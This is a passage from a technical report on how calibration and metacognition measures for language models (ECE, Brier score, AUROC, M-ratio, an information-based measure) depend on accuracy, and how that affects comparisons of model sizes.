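Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have been more aware of their own capability, although they still could not solve the questions. But ECE would fall in the same way if the larger models had only spread their probability more evenly over the four answer letters. MMLU's right answers are spread over all four, so a model that can't make use of a question predicts the next token best by giving each letter a probability of about 0.25. A small model might favour one letter regardless of the question, and a larger one might have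 learned how answer letters are generally distributed without learning anything about which questions it can answer.

Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4B model through its training. MMLU accuracy barely grew, but ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it rose, possibly because of overfitting. ECE can therefore fall without more parameters. On next-token prediction, ECE settled at a low level early in training while accuracy continued to rise, so the model's confidence must have risen too.

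If the larger models did know their limits, they should have been more confident on the few MMLU questions that they could answer. Their low average confidence doesn't show whether they were. That would take a measure of discrimination such as AUROC, which is missing for these models, but a study by Plaut and colleagues gives some indication of what it might show. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 post-trained models on five multiple-choice tests, with two wordings of the prompt. The weakest, Falcon 7B, answered 29.1% of the questions correctly, roughly what guessing would give, and its average AUROC was 0.518. Its probabilities separated right from wrong answers significantly better than chance in only one of the ten combinations of test and prompt. The probabilities of the ten most accurate models did so in 99 of 100 combinations.

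Falcon 7B is a post-trained model from another family, so this does not settle the question for Pythia, but it shows that a model near chance can have confidences with almost no information about whether its answers are correct. Flatter guessing is enough to explain the MMLU result, so evidence for greater self-knowledge would have to come from a measure other than ECE.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the size comparison with four other model families. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA 2, OPT and FLAN-T5 (which is post-trained). The trend had exceptions in the first LLaMA family, and the researchers conclude that factors other than size may affect it.

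Training the 7B LLaMA model further on instructions generally worsened its calibration, although accuracy stayed fairly stable, so most of the change must have come from confidence. Instructions and replies generated by another model worsened calibration more than ones written by volunteers, which were more varied. The damage was smaller when only a small set of added parameters was trained. A final stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback did not clearly worsen calibration further.

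### GPT2-XL and the larger LLaMA models

Open questions have no minimum confidence of 1/*K*, so a weak model can give very low probabilities to all its answers. This affects a well-known exception to the trend of larger models being better calibrated. *LitCab* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) proposes a small added layer that corrects a model's confidence, and also compares existing models from 1.5B to 30B parameters. It measures confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and uses GPT-4 to judge whether the answer is right. It reports that GPT2-XL, the smallest model, was better calibrated than the larger ones.

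The table gives their results for base models on three short-answer tests: Natural Questions (NQ), SciQ and TriviaQA. The accuracy shown is for the more confident half of each model's answers.

| Model | NQ: accuracy | NQ: ECE | SciQ: accuracy | SciQ: ECE | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL 1.5B | 6.2% | 0.045 | 25.8% | 0.059 | 10.0% | 0.063 |
| GPT-J 6B | 14.6% | 0.059 | 62.0% | 0.133 | 27.0% | 0.068 |
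| LLaMA 7B | 35.8% | 0.144 | 75.6% | 0.126 | 47.4% | 0.137 |
| LLaMA 13B | 40.2% | 0.123 | 79.6% | 0.117 | 56.4% | 0.133 |
| LLaMA 30B | 46.6% | 0.169 | 87.4% | 0.107 | 46.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 0.171 | 76.4% | 0.094 | 50.0% | 0.112 |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.8% | 0.139 | 84.4% | 0.102 | 45.4% | 0.087 |

A model that gave the same answers as GPT2-XL but always reported zero confidence would have an ECE and a Brier score equal to its accuracy. On NQ, that accuracy was between 3.1% and 6.2%, assuming the less confident half of the answers was no more accurate than the more confident half. GPT2-XL's actual ECE was 0.045 and its Brier score was 0.055, so its confidences may have been no better than always reporting zero. The same holds on TriviaQA, where accuracy was between 5% and 10%, ECE was 0.063 and the Brier score was 0.069.

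GPT2-XL's result is more impressive on SciQ, where its probabilities gave an ECE of 0.059, compared with at least 0.129 if it had reported zero every time. Liu and colleagues attribute the good scores to GPT2-XL and GPT-J seldom being overconfident, especially in their wrong answers. On tests where nearly every answer is wrong, a model can achieve that just by giving generally low probabilities. LLaMA 30B had a lower ECE than GPT2-XL on TriviaQA.

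Within the LLaMA family, average ECE over the three tests fell from 0.136 at 7B to 0.124 at 13B and 0.109 at 30B. In Llama 2 it fell from 0.126 to 0.109. Results on single tests were less regular. On TriviaQA, the largest model in each family had the lowest ECE even though its more confident answers were less accurate than those of the next smaller model, so higher accuracy is unlikely to explain the fall there. The 30B model also ran with compressed weights, so it differed from the others in more than size. Tests with longer answers showed no consistent trend. From 7B to 30B, LLaMA's ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.105 on biographies but rose from 0.108 to 0.142 on WikiQA, which asks for answers of about a sentence.

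Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect in the Brier score. They trained a 52B model to predict, from a trivia question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and then tested these predictions on other tasks. Discrimination was about equally weak on GSM8k, a set of math word problems (AUROC 0.62), and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage (0.61). But the Brier score was much better on GSM8k (0.20) than on LAMBADA (0.43). The model predicted a low chance of success on both tasks. These predictions were mostly right on GSM8k because the model failed most of the problems, but it did much better on LAMBADA than it had predicted. Kadavath and colleagues therefore call the GSM8k score somewhat misleading.

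### Little room for overconfidence on easy tasks

On easy tasks the limits are reversed. An overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed 1 − *a*, whereas an underconfident model's ECE can be as high as *a* − 1/*K* when confidence is an option probability. With four options, the limits are:

| Accuracy | Highest ECE from overconfidence | Highest ECE from underconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
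| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.70 |

When a model's accuracy is near 100%, only underconfidence can produce a large calibration error. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared models on multiple-choice questions about patient records. Llama 3.1 70B was right 95.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.123. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.043 of this, the model's error rate, so at least 0.080 came from confidences that were too low. Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same accuracy, 95.0%, but an ECE of 0.039. The two models have the same number of parameters, so neither size nor accuracy explains the threefold difference in ECE.

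Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested several models on 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations. Some were "System One" models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and generate no text. GPT-6 Luna, used in the same way, answered 97.7% of the Spanish versions correctly but was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.928. Its ECE was therefore at least 0.049, about twice the maximum of 0.023 that overconfidence could have produced at that accuracy. Jev, a System One model, was less accurate at 93.0%, but its mean confidence was within 0.015 of its accuracy.

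Jev was well calibrated on the examination but overconfident on a harder task. Madrid-García and colleagues also gave the models 52 case descriptions in English, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses, including the correct one. Compared with the English examination questions, Jev's accuracy fell by 42 points to 50.0%, but its mean confidence fell by only 26 points, to 0.659. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, the share correct fell from 98.5% to 84.6%, although only 13 cases had answers with that much confidence.

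Easy tests also leave few wrong answers to study. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model in the same comparison, got one examination question wrong out of 172. Its AUROC therefore depends entirely on how its confidence in that answer ranks against its confidence in the other 171. Two models that score this high may differ greatly in how well they recognise their mistakes, but the test produces too few errors to measure the difference.

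### Why a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero

As Minderer and colleagues point out, chance variation gives even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above zero, by an amount that depends on accuracy. For a bin of *n* answers that each have a probability *p* of being right and a confidence of exactly *p*, the average difference between the share of right answers and *p* is approximately

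$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected absolute gap between confidence and accuracy over 100 answers is 0.040 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.017 at 0.95. For a model that guesses at random and reports a confidence of 0.25, its true chance of being right, the gap is 0.035. These gaps affect comparisons between two perfectly calibrated models tested on 1,000 questions, with the answers grouped into ten bins of 100. If one model's confidences are all close to 0.5 and the other's are all close to 0.95, the second will appear better calibrated by about 0.023. Four times as many questions would halve this difference.

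This bias affects large calibration errors much less. If a bin's accuracy is truly 0.30 below its confidence, chance makes the measured difference slightly larger in some samples and slightly smaller in others. These deviations cancel on average, but they cannot when the true difference is zero.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, generated artificial answers from these curves, and compared the measured calibration error with the true error, which they could calculate. The bias grew as the true error shrank and was worst for perfectly calibrated models. They computed calibration error by averaging squared differences and taking the square root, so their figures do not apply exactly to ordinary ECE.

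Putting more answers in each bin reduces chance variation, but it also lets more overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out within a bin. Because of this cancellation, a binned measure with unlimited data can underestimate the true error but not overestimate it. The best number of bins depends on the size of the test. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers. Bins of equal width worked worse because most of an accurate classifier's confidences are near 1, which leaves the other bins almost empty.

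They also recommend two estimators. The first, taken from earlier work on weather forecasts, estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. For squared differences, this bias is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The correction is therefore larger for a model that is right half the time than for one that is nearly always right, and comparisons between models of different accuracy need that adjustment.

The second estimator, which they devised, chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next, since a sensible model should not become less accurate as its confidence rises. On simulations of real classifiers, its average bias was about 30% smaller than the first estimator's, but the first did better on perfectly calibrated models. For a model near chance, accuracy doesn't rise with confidence, so the second estimator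 will often stop after very few bins and give a result close to the size of the overconfidence gap.

Both estimators correct for chance variation only. Neither removes the fall in calibration error that comes from higher accuracy at unchanged confidence.

Even the better estimators are unreliable on small tests. In the simulations, they needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 answers they reliably detected only errors above 10%. Jev's ECE on the rheumatology examination was 0.030 in Spanish and 0.010 in English. With 172 questions in each language, neither figure is clearly different from zero or from the other.

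## Measures that try to separate calibration from accuracy

Some measures try to divide a model's score into a part that comes from accuracy and a part that comes from the quality of its confidence. The oldest comes from weather forecasting. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score. Sort the answers into groups with the same confidence, so that group *k* has *n*ₖ answers with confidence *c*ₖ, of which a share *a*ₖ is right. Then

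$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+a(1-a)$$

The calibration term is the average squared difference between confidence and the share of correct answers. Its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in accuracy, so that confidence separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones. The last term, *a*(1 − *a*), depends only on accuracy and is largest when accuracy is 50%.

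Suppose a small model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right. A large model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% of those right, and gives the other half 0.7 and gets 70% of those right.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.01 |
| *a*(1 − *a*) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.15 |

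Both models are perfectly calibrated, so none of the large model's 0.10 advantage in Brier score comes from calibration. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.09 of it and better resolution for 0.01. Someone who saw only the two Brier scores could easily conclude that the large model was much better calibrated.

However, the calibration term still depends on accuracy after the split. In the ten-answer example at the start of the report, one more right answer at a confidence of 0.9 lowered the Brier score from 0.285 to 0.205. In Murphy's formula, 0.04 of that fall comes from the calibration term, 0.03 from *a*(1 − *a*) and 0.01 from resolution. Half of the improvement therefore counts as better calibration, although no confidence changed. For a model with constant confidence *q*, the calibration term is (*q* − *a*)², which changes with accuracy, as expected calibration error (ECE) does.

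### Comparing models after temperature scaling

Another approach is to correct each model's general overconfidence or underconfidence before comparing them. Temperature scaling does this with one number per model, the temperature *T*, and leaves its accuracy unchanged. If *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for option *i* (its log-probability will do), the adjusted probability is

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

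If a small model has a higher ECE than a large one before temperature scaling but not after, the difference came from general overconfidence or underconfidence that a single temperature parameter could correct.

This comparison covers only adjusted models, but people normally use a model without the adjustment. A low ECE after adjustment may also mean only that the confidences have become uninformative. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show this in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* with a deliberately trivial method. They measured an image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 photographs, then used that figure as the confidence for every answer on 40,000 others.

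| Version of the classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 85.14% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct category. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all categories, so it is higher than the version that scores only the chosen answer. The other two columns show that the trivial method made the probabilities worse, even though it is the best of the three by accuracy and ECE.

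Chidambaram and Ge therefore advise researchers always to report a proper scoring rule alongside ECE and accuracy. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood are proper scoring rules, but ECE is not. Many influential papers, including early ones on language models, reported only ECE and accuracy.

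They also recommend choosing a calibration error that corresponds to the same scoring rule. The squared calibration term corresponds to the Brier score, as in Murphy's formula, but they prove that ordinary ECE, which uses absolute values, does not correspond to any loss of this type. Their reliability diagram adds a curve showing how often each confidence occurs and a band around the calibration line. The width of the band is the part of the loss that calibration error does not explain. The trivial method has a tiny calibration error but a very wide band.

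The version of the Brier score that counts only the chosen answer can be misleadingly low for an inaccurate model. Suppose a model answers ten-option questions, always chooses a wrong option, and gives it a confidence of 0.11. Its score is 0.11², or 0.012, which looks excellent. If the score includes the squared errors on all ten options, it is about 0.90, no better than spreading probability evenly. Chidambaram and Ge prove the general result and recommend the full version. Open questions have no list of options to score, so for them the short version should be reported with accuracy.

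### How closely each score follows accuracy

A proper score penalizes uninformative confidence, but it also depends on accuracy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how much. The paper examines which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, since a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability on those benchmarks as progress on safety. For calibration, the researchers correlated two scores with accuracy across 26 post-trained language models, 27 base models and 44 image classifiers. They reversed the scores so that a positive correlation means more accurate models appear better calibrated.

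| Models | Test | Correlation of Brier score with accuracy | Correlation of RMS calibration error with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained language models | MMLU | 0.955 | 0.201 |
| Base language models | MMLU | 0.986 | 0.025 |
| Image classifiers | ImageNet | 0.985 | 0.152 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.815. Across models, the Brier score therefore measures almost the same thing as accuracy. Tuning the temperature or using other tests did not change the results much. Ren and colleagues used the version of the Brier score that covers all the options, which Chidambaram and Ge recommend.

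The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Chidambaram and Ge compare ways of adjusting one model, and accuracy hardly varies in such a comparison. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score may isolate calibration there, although they still prefer RMS calibration error. They object more strongly to comparing different models by the Brier score, which they call highly misleading. A study of model size compares different models, so a Brier score that isn't split into Murphy's three terms provides little information about calibration.

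RMS calibration error may still depend on accuracy despite the low correlations. Higher accuracy lowers the error of overconfident models and raises that of underconfident ones, so the two effects can cancel in a correlation across a set of models that includes both. Differences in confidence between model families can also hide the effect. Yang and colleagues found a clearer relationship (−0.67) when they correlated changes in accuracy with changes in ECE within pairs of models on the same test.

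The near-zero correlation for base models is some evidence about size, because it implies that more accurate base models were generally more confident too. If their confidence had stayed at one high level while accuracy rose, the more accurate models would have had much lower calibration error.

### Why discrimination improves with accuracy

AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, avoids some of these problems because it uses only the order of the confidences. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence would change a model's ECE but not its AUROC. In the example above, ECE is zero for both models, but AUROC is 0.50 for the small model and 0.66 for the large one. AUROC therefore shows a difference in how informative their confidences are, which ECE does not.

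But AUROC also tends to rise with accuracy. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that people who are guessing can't tell which guesses will turn out right, even with perfect self-knowledge. The more they have to guess, the lower their AUROC.

AUROC can rise with accuracy even when a model's self-knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of two-option questions correctly with a confidence of 1.0, and guesses on the rest with a confidence of 0.5. Its confidence always reflects whether it is guessing, so its self-knowledge could not be better. Its accuracy is (1 + *k*)/2 and its AUROC is 0.5 + *k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 20%, the model has 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.67. If *k* is 80%, it has 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94.

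A rise in AUROC with model size therefore helps users separate right answers from wrong ones. But it is weak evidence that larger models judge their own answers better. Showing that would require a measure of how good a model's confidence is at a given level of performance.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Psychologists studying people's confidence in their own decisions have had the same problem for decades. They call the ability to judge one's own answers metacognition, and their usual measures of it come from signal detection theory, a model of decisions between two alternatives. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes these measures and applies them to language models.

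Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces a value on an internal scale. The values for positive and negative sentences form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the person or model answers "positive" whenever the value exceeds some threshold. Performance is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, called *d*′:

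$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here the hit rate is the share of positive sentences called positive, the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences called positive, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, *d*′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Unlike accuracy, *d*′ does not depend on a general preference for one of the two answers.

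An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same internal value, with more confidence the further the value lay from the threshold. The theory can therefore predict how well such an observer's confidence would separate right from wrong answers at any *d*′. Meta-*d*′ reverses this calculation, starting from the confidence ratings that someone actually gave. It is the *d*′ at which an ideal observer's confidence would separate right from wrong answers as well as those ratings do.

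The M-ratio is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. If *d*′ is 2 and meta-*d*′ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, and the confidence ratings reflect only part of the information behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means they reflect all of it. Because the denominator rises with performance, a person who does well on an easy task should get no automatic advantage.

### Evidence from people

Guggenmos simulated observers whose performance varied but whose confidence always contained the same amount of random noise, so the quality of their self-assessment was constant. AUROC and meta-*d*′ still rose with performance. The M-ratio was much steadier, but it dropped towards zero when performance was near chance and declined slightly when accuracy exceeded about 80%.

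Guggenmos then used the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with data from 6,912 people. He calculated performance from one half of each person's answers and the M-ratio from the other half, so that the same measurement error couldn't affect both. The M-ratio still fell slightly as *d*′ rose, with a slope of −0.08. Subtracting *d*′ from meta-*d*′ instead of dividing gave a steeper slope of −0.17, and he advises against that measure. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed the trend in his main analysis, though a weak trend remained when he pooled all the participants.

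The M-ratio is also noisy. Even among people who had given at least 400 answers and performed clearly above chance, 2.4% had a negative ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 answers per person, 10% of ratios were above 1.5. A language model can answer thousands of questions, which reduces this noise if the benchmark is long enough.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large human datasets. Some measures were new, such as a person's AUROC divided by the AUROC that signal detection theory predicts at that person's level of performance. AUROC, meta-*d*′ and the other uncorrected measures depended strongly on task performance, as did the new AUROC ratio and every measure that corrects by subtraction. None of the 17 had every desirable property, and none was clearly better than the M-ratio.

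Besides performance, the M-ratio also depends on how cautiously people respond, meaning how much evidence they gather before they decide, according to *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*. The effect appeared in simulations, in two experiments that used instructions to manipulate the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and in four datasets without such instructions. If language models behave similarly, a model's M-ratio could change with how much it reasons before answering, whatever its size.

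These results suggest how the M-ratio could mislead in a comparison of model sizes. A small model near chance may get an unstable or very low ratio. Among models well above chance, the downward trend would slightly lower the ratio of the more accurate model. If the human results carry over to language models, a steady rise in the ratio from medium to large models would therefore be hard to explain by accuracy alone.

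### The M-ratio in language models

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models had to say whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

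The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence was informative but fell short of the ideal. AUROC closely followed performance, and its rank correlation with *d*′ was 0.9 across the nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks in the same way as *d*′, but the M-ratio did not differ significantly. The M-ratio therefore suggests that these two models judge their own answers about equally well on all three tasks, and that their AUROC varies because the tasks differ in difficulty.

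M-ratio and AUROC mostly agreed when different models did the same task. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's *d*′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its M-ratio was also higher, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the difference mattered in practice. The rankings were reversed when both model and task differed. Mistral judging speech and writing had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek judging sentiment, but DeepSeek had a higher AUROC and a higher *d*′.

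Two studies can also get different M-ratios for the same model because they ask for its confidence differently. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Dai on verbalised confidence. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, over three quarters of the replies fell on three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 consistently gave higher M-ratios.

### A withdrawn result and its replacement

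Signal detection theory requires a choice between two alternatives, which most questions put to language models don't offer. Some researchers have applied the M-ratio to open questions anyway, by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. An early version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) did this, but Cacioli has since withdrawn the results.

The method has no way to calculate *d*′ separately for open questions. With "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives, *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio has to be close to 1. The remaining variation comes from a mismatch with the theory's assumption that the two bell curves have equal width. In Cacioli's data, ranking the models by M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by a separate measure of that mismatch (rank correlation 0.95).

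Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, had used the same method to compare two number formats for storing the weights of one 8B model. On the same 3,000 questions, the M-ratio for art and literature was 0.61 in the compressed format and 1.54 in the fuller one. The rankings of four subject areas by M-ratio were uncorrelated between the two formats, while their rankings by AUROC were identical. All the *d*′ values were below 0.9, and dividing by a small *d*′ makes the M-ratio unstable. This probably explains why these ratios were so far from 1, so they are not evidence that the number format changed the model's self-knowledge.

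The replacement measure in Cacioli's revised paper comes from information theory and needs no choice between two alternatives. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})},\qquad H=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

*H* is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right when one knows only the model's accuracy. *I*, the mutual information, is how much also knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty on average. The measure is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is right. Small samples inflate the measure, so Cacioli shuffled the confidences 2,000 times and subtracted the average value that the shuffled data produced by chance.

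The paper covers four models of 7B to 9B parameters and takes confidence from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives results for 5,000 TriviaQA questions and, in the last column, for 3,000 from Natural Questions (NQ).

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: information measure | NQ: information measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
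| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the most informative model's confidence carried about twice as much information, relative to the uncertainty, as the least informative model's. The rank correlation between this measure and accuracy was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on NQ. The TriviaQA correlation is weak evidence because, with only four models, a random order would give a value of −0.80 or lower one time in six. Cacioli states that Gemma 2 was the least informative on both tests, but the reported value for Mistral is lower on NQ. The order of the two Llama 3 versions also reverses between the tests, so the results do not show a consistent effect of post-training.

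When each model answered only the half of the TriviaQA questions on which it was most confident, accuracy rose by 26.3 points for base Llama 3 and by 17.4 for Gemma 2. The four models ranked in the same order by this gain as by the information measure.

An earlier version of the paper had reported a perfect inverse relationship between the new measure and accuracy on TriviaQA. Much of this relationship came from errors by the automatic marking program, which often rejected right answers inside longer sentences. The models differed in how much they wrote, so the errors affected some more than others. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Corrected marking raised Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered its information measure from 0.328 to 0.206, which took it from first place to third. Some marking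 errors remain. A comparison of model sizes would have the same problem if larger models wrote longer or shorter answers than smaller ones.

Dividing by the uncertainty does not remove the influence of accuracy either. For the model that either has the answer or guesses, and always distinguishes the two cases, the information measure is 0.18 at 60% accuracy and 0.57 at 90%. Like AUROC, it rises when a model has to guess less often. In Cacioli's data, it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both tests.

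### What is known about model size

None of these three 2026 studies compares sizes within a model family. Cacioli's models all have between 7B and 9B parameters, and the developers of GPT-5 and Mistral-Medium-2508 have not disclosed the models' sizes. Such a comparison would be straightforward on two-alternative tasks, which suit the M-ratio best. Researchers can also turn multiple-choice questions into two-option questions, as Wang and colleagues did for a closely related ratio.

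Liu and colleagues report in their survey that larger models generally do better on measures of metacognition, including ones that correct for performance. But they caution that the evidence comes from few models, either below 9B parameters or of undisclosed size, and from tasks that differ between studies. They also rely on Cacioli's earlier M-ratio results in several places, including for a claim that post-training weakens self-assessment on science questions.

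Sha and colleagues found an exception to this trend among models that reason before answering. In some families, the smallest model had the best discrimination, even though the larger ones got more answers right. Sha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes an answer harder for the model to assess. Their tasks all involved manipulating digits, so the result may not extend to other questions.

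## Comparing large and small models at matched accuracy

None of these measures completely removes the effect of accuracy. A more direct approach is to compare a small and a large model on sets of answers with the same share correct, as Yang and colleagues did in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. The paper's propositions also show how higher accuracy alone can lower expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

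Three of the eight pairs of models differ in size: Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B parameters), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20B and 120B, both set to high reasoning effort). The models answered 1,500 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 600 factual questions from FreshQA, 198 expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, 200 reasoning problems from LiveBench, and 2,841 multiple-choice questions on computer science, chemistry and physics from MMLU-Pro. The larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were 13 to 30 points more accurate than the smaller ones. The difference in accuracy between the two GPT-OSS models ranged from 18.5 points on TriviaQA to 1.5 on MMLU-Pro.

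Yang and colleagues measured verbalised confidence, P(True) and sampled confidence. For the first two, they showed a model its own full response. They calculated sampled confidence as the share of ten responses whose answer agreed with the first one.

### Three ways to match accuracy

The simplest of their three methods, instance alignment, keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41.4% of the time and the 72B model 71.7%. The two models were both right or both wrong on 1,003 of the 1,500 questions. These figures imply that both were right on about 600 and both wrong on about 403, so each model has an accuracy of 59.8% on the questions kept. Nearly all the discarded questions are ones that only the 72B model got right. Across all eight model pairs and five datasets, the method kept 55% to 93% of the questions, with a median of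 78%.

Distribution alignment keeps every answer but gives right and wrong answers different weights. To move a model from its own accuracy *a* to a target accuracy *t*, each answer gets the weight

$$w=\frac{t}{a}\ \text{ if it is right},\qquad w=\frac{1-t}{1-a}\ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, weighting the 72B model's answers lowers its accuracy to 41.4%, the same as the 7B model's. Each right answer from the 72B model counts as 0.58 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.07. The 7B model's scores don't change. Very unequal weights make a result less precise because a few answers determine most of it. Yang and colleagues checked for this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision. It was at least half the actual number of answers in 115 of 120 cases, but only 14% in the worst case.

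Instance and distribution alignment are both forms of outcome matching, since they select or reweight answers according to whether they were right. The third method, candidate alignment, changes the task so that both models rate the same pool of candidate answers, instead of each rating only its own. The share of right answers is therefore the same for both.

### Rankings before and after matching

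The table gives ECE for two of the size pairs on TriviaQA, with verbalised confidence.

| Comparison | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.250 | 0.118 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 | 0.311 | 0.170 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.270 | 0.114 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 | 0.257 | 0.114 |

Before matching, the larger model in each pair had an ECE about 0.12 or 0.13 lower. After distribution alignment, the 72B Qwen2.5 model's ECE was 0.072 higher than the smaller model's. The larger GPT-OSS model had the lower ECE in every row, although the published figures for that pair have a problem, described below.

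If the Qwen2.5 models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence was their accuracy plus their unmatched ECE, or about 0.74 for the 7B model and 0.92 for the 72B model. By this estimate, the 72B model's ECE was 12 points lower even though its confidence was 18 points higher, because its accuracy was 30 points higher.

The three methods remove different amounts of the advantage. Instance alignment makes the two Qwen2.5 models almost equal, while candidate alignment leaves the 72B model ahead by 0.098. Depending on the row of the table, the larger model can appear clearly worse calibrated, about the same or clearly better.

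Yang and colleagues also derive when a reversal occurs. For the Brier score, the unmatched difference between two models is their difference at the common accuracy *t* plus a term for their different mixes of right and wrong answers. The ranking reverses when the second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the 72B model's Brier score was 0.107 better before matching and 0.075 worse after reweighting, so the different mix of answers accounted for a 0.182 advantage in the unmatched comparison.

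Among the size pairs, between 0% and 53% of rankings reversed, depending on the confidence method, the score and the way of matching. Reversals were about as common on the two sets of factual questions (35%) as on the three harder sets (37%). Across all eight pairs, reversals were much less common when the two models differed by under 10 points in accuracy, but above that level they did not keep increasing with the difference. This agrees with the correlation of −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45) that Yang and colleagues report between differences in accuracy and in ECE.

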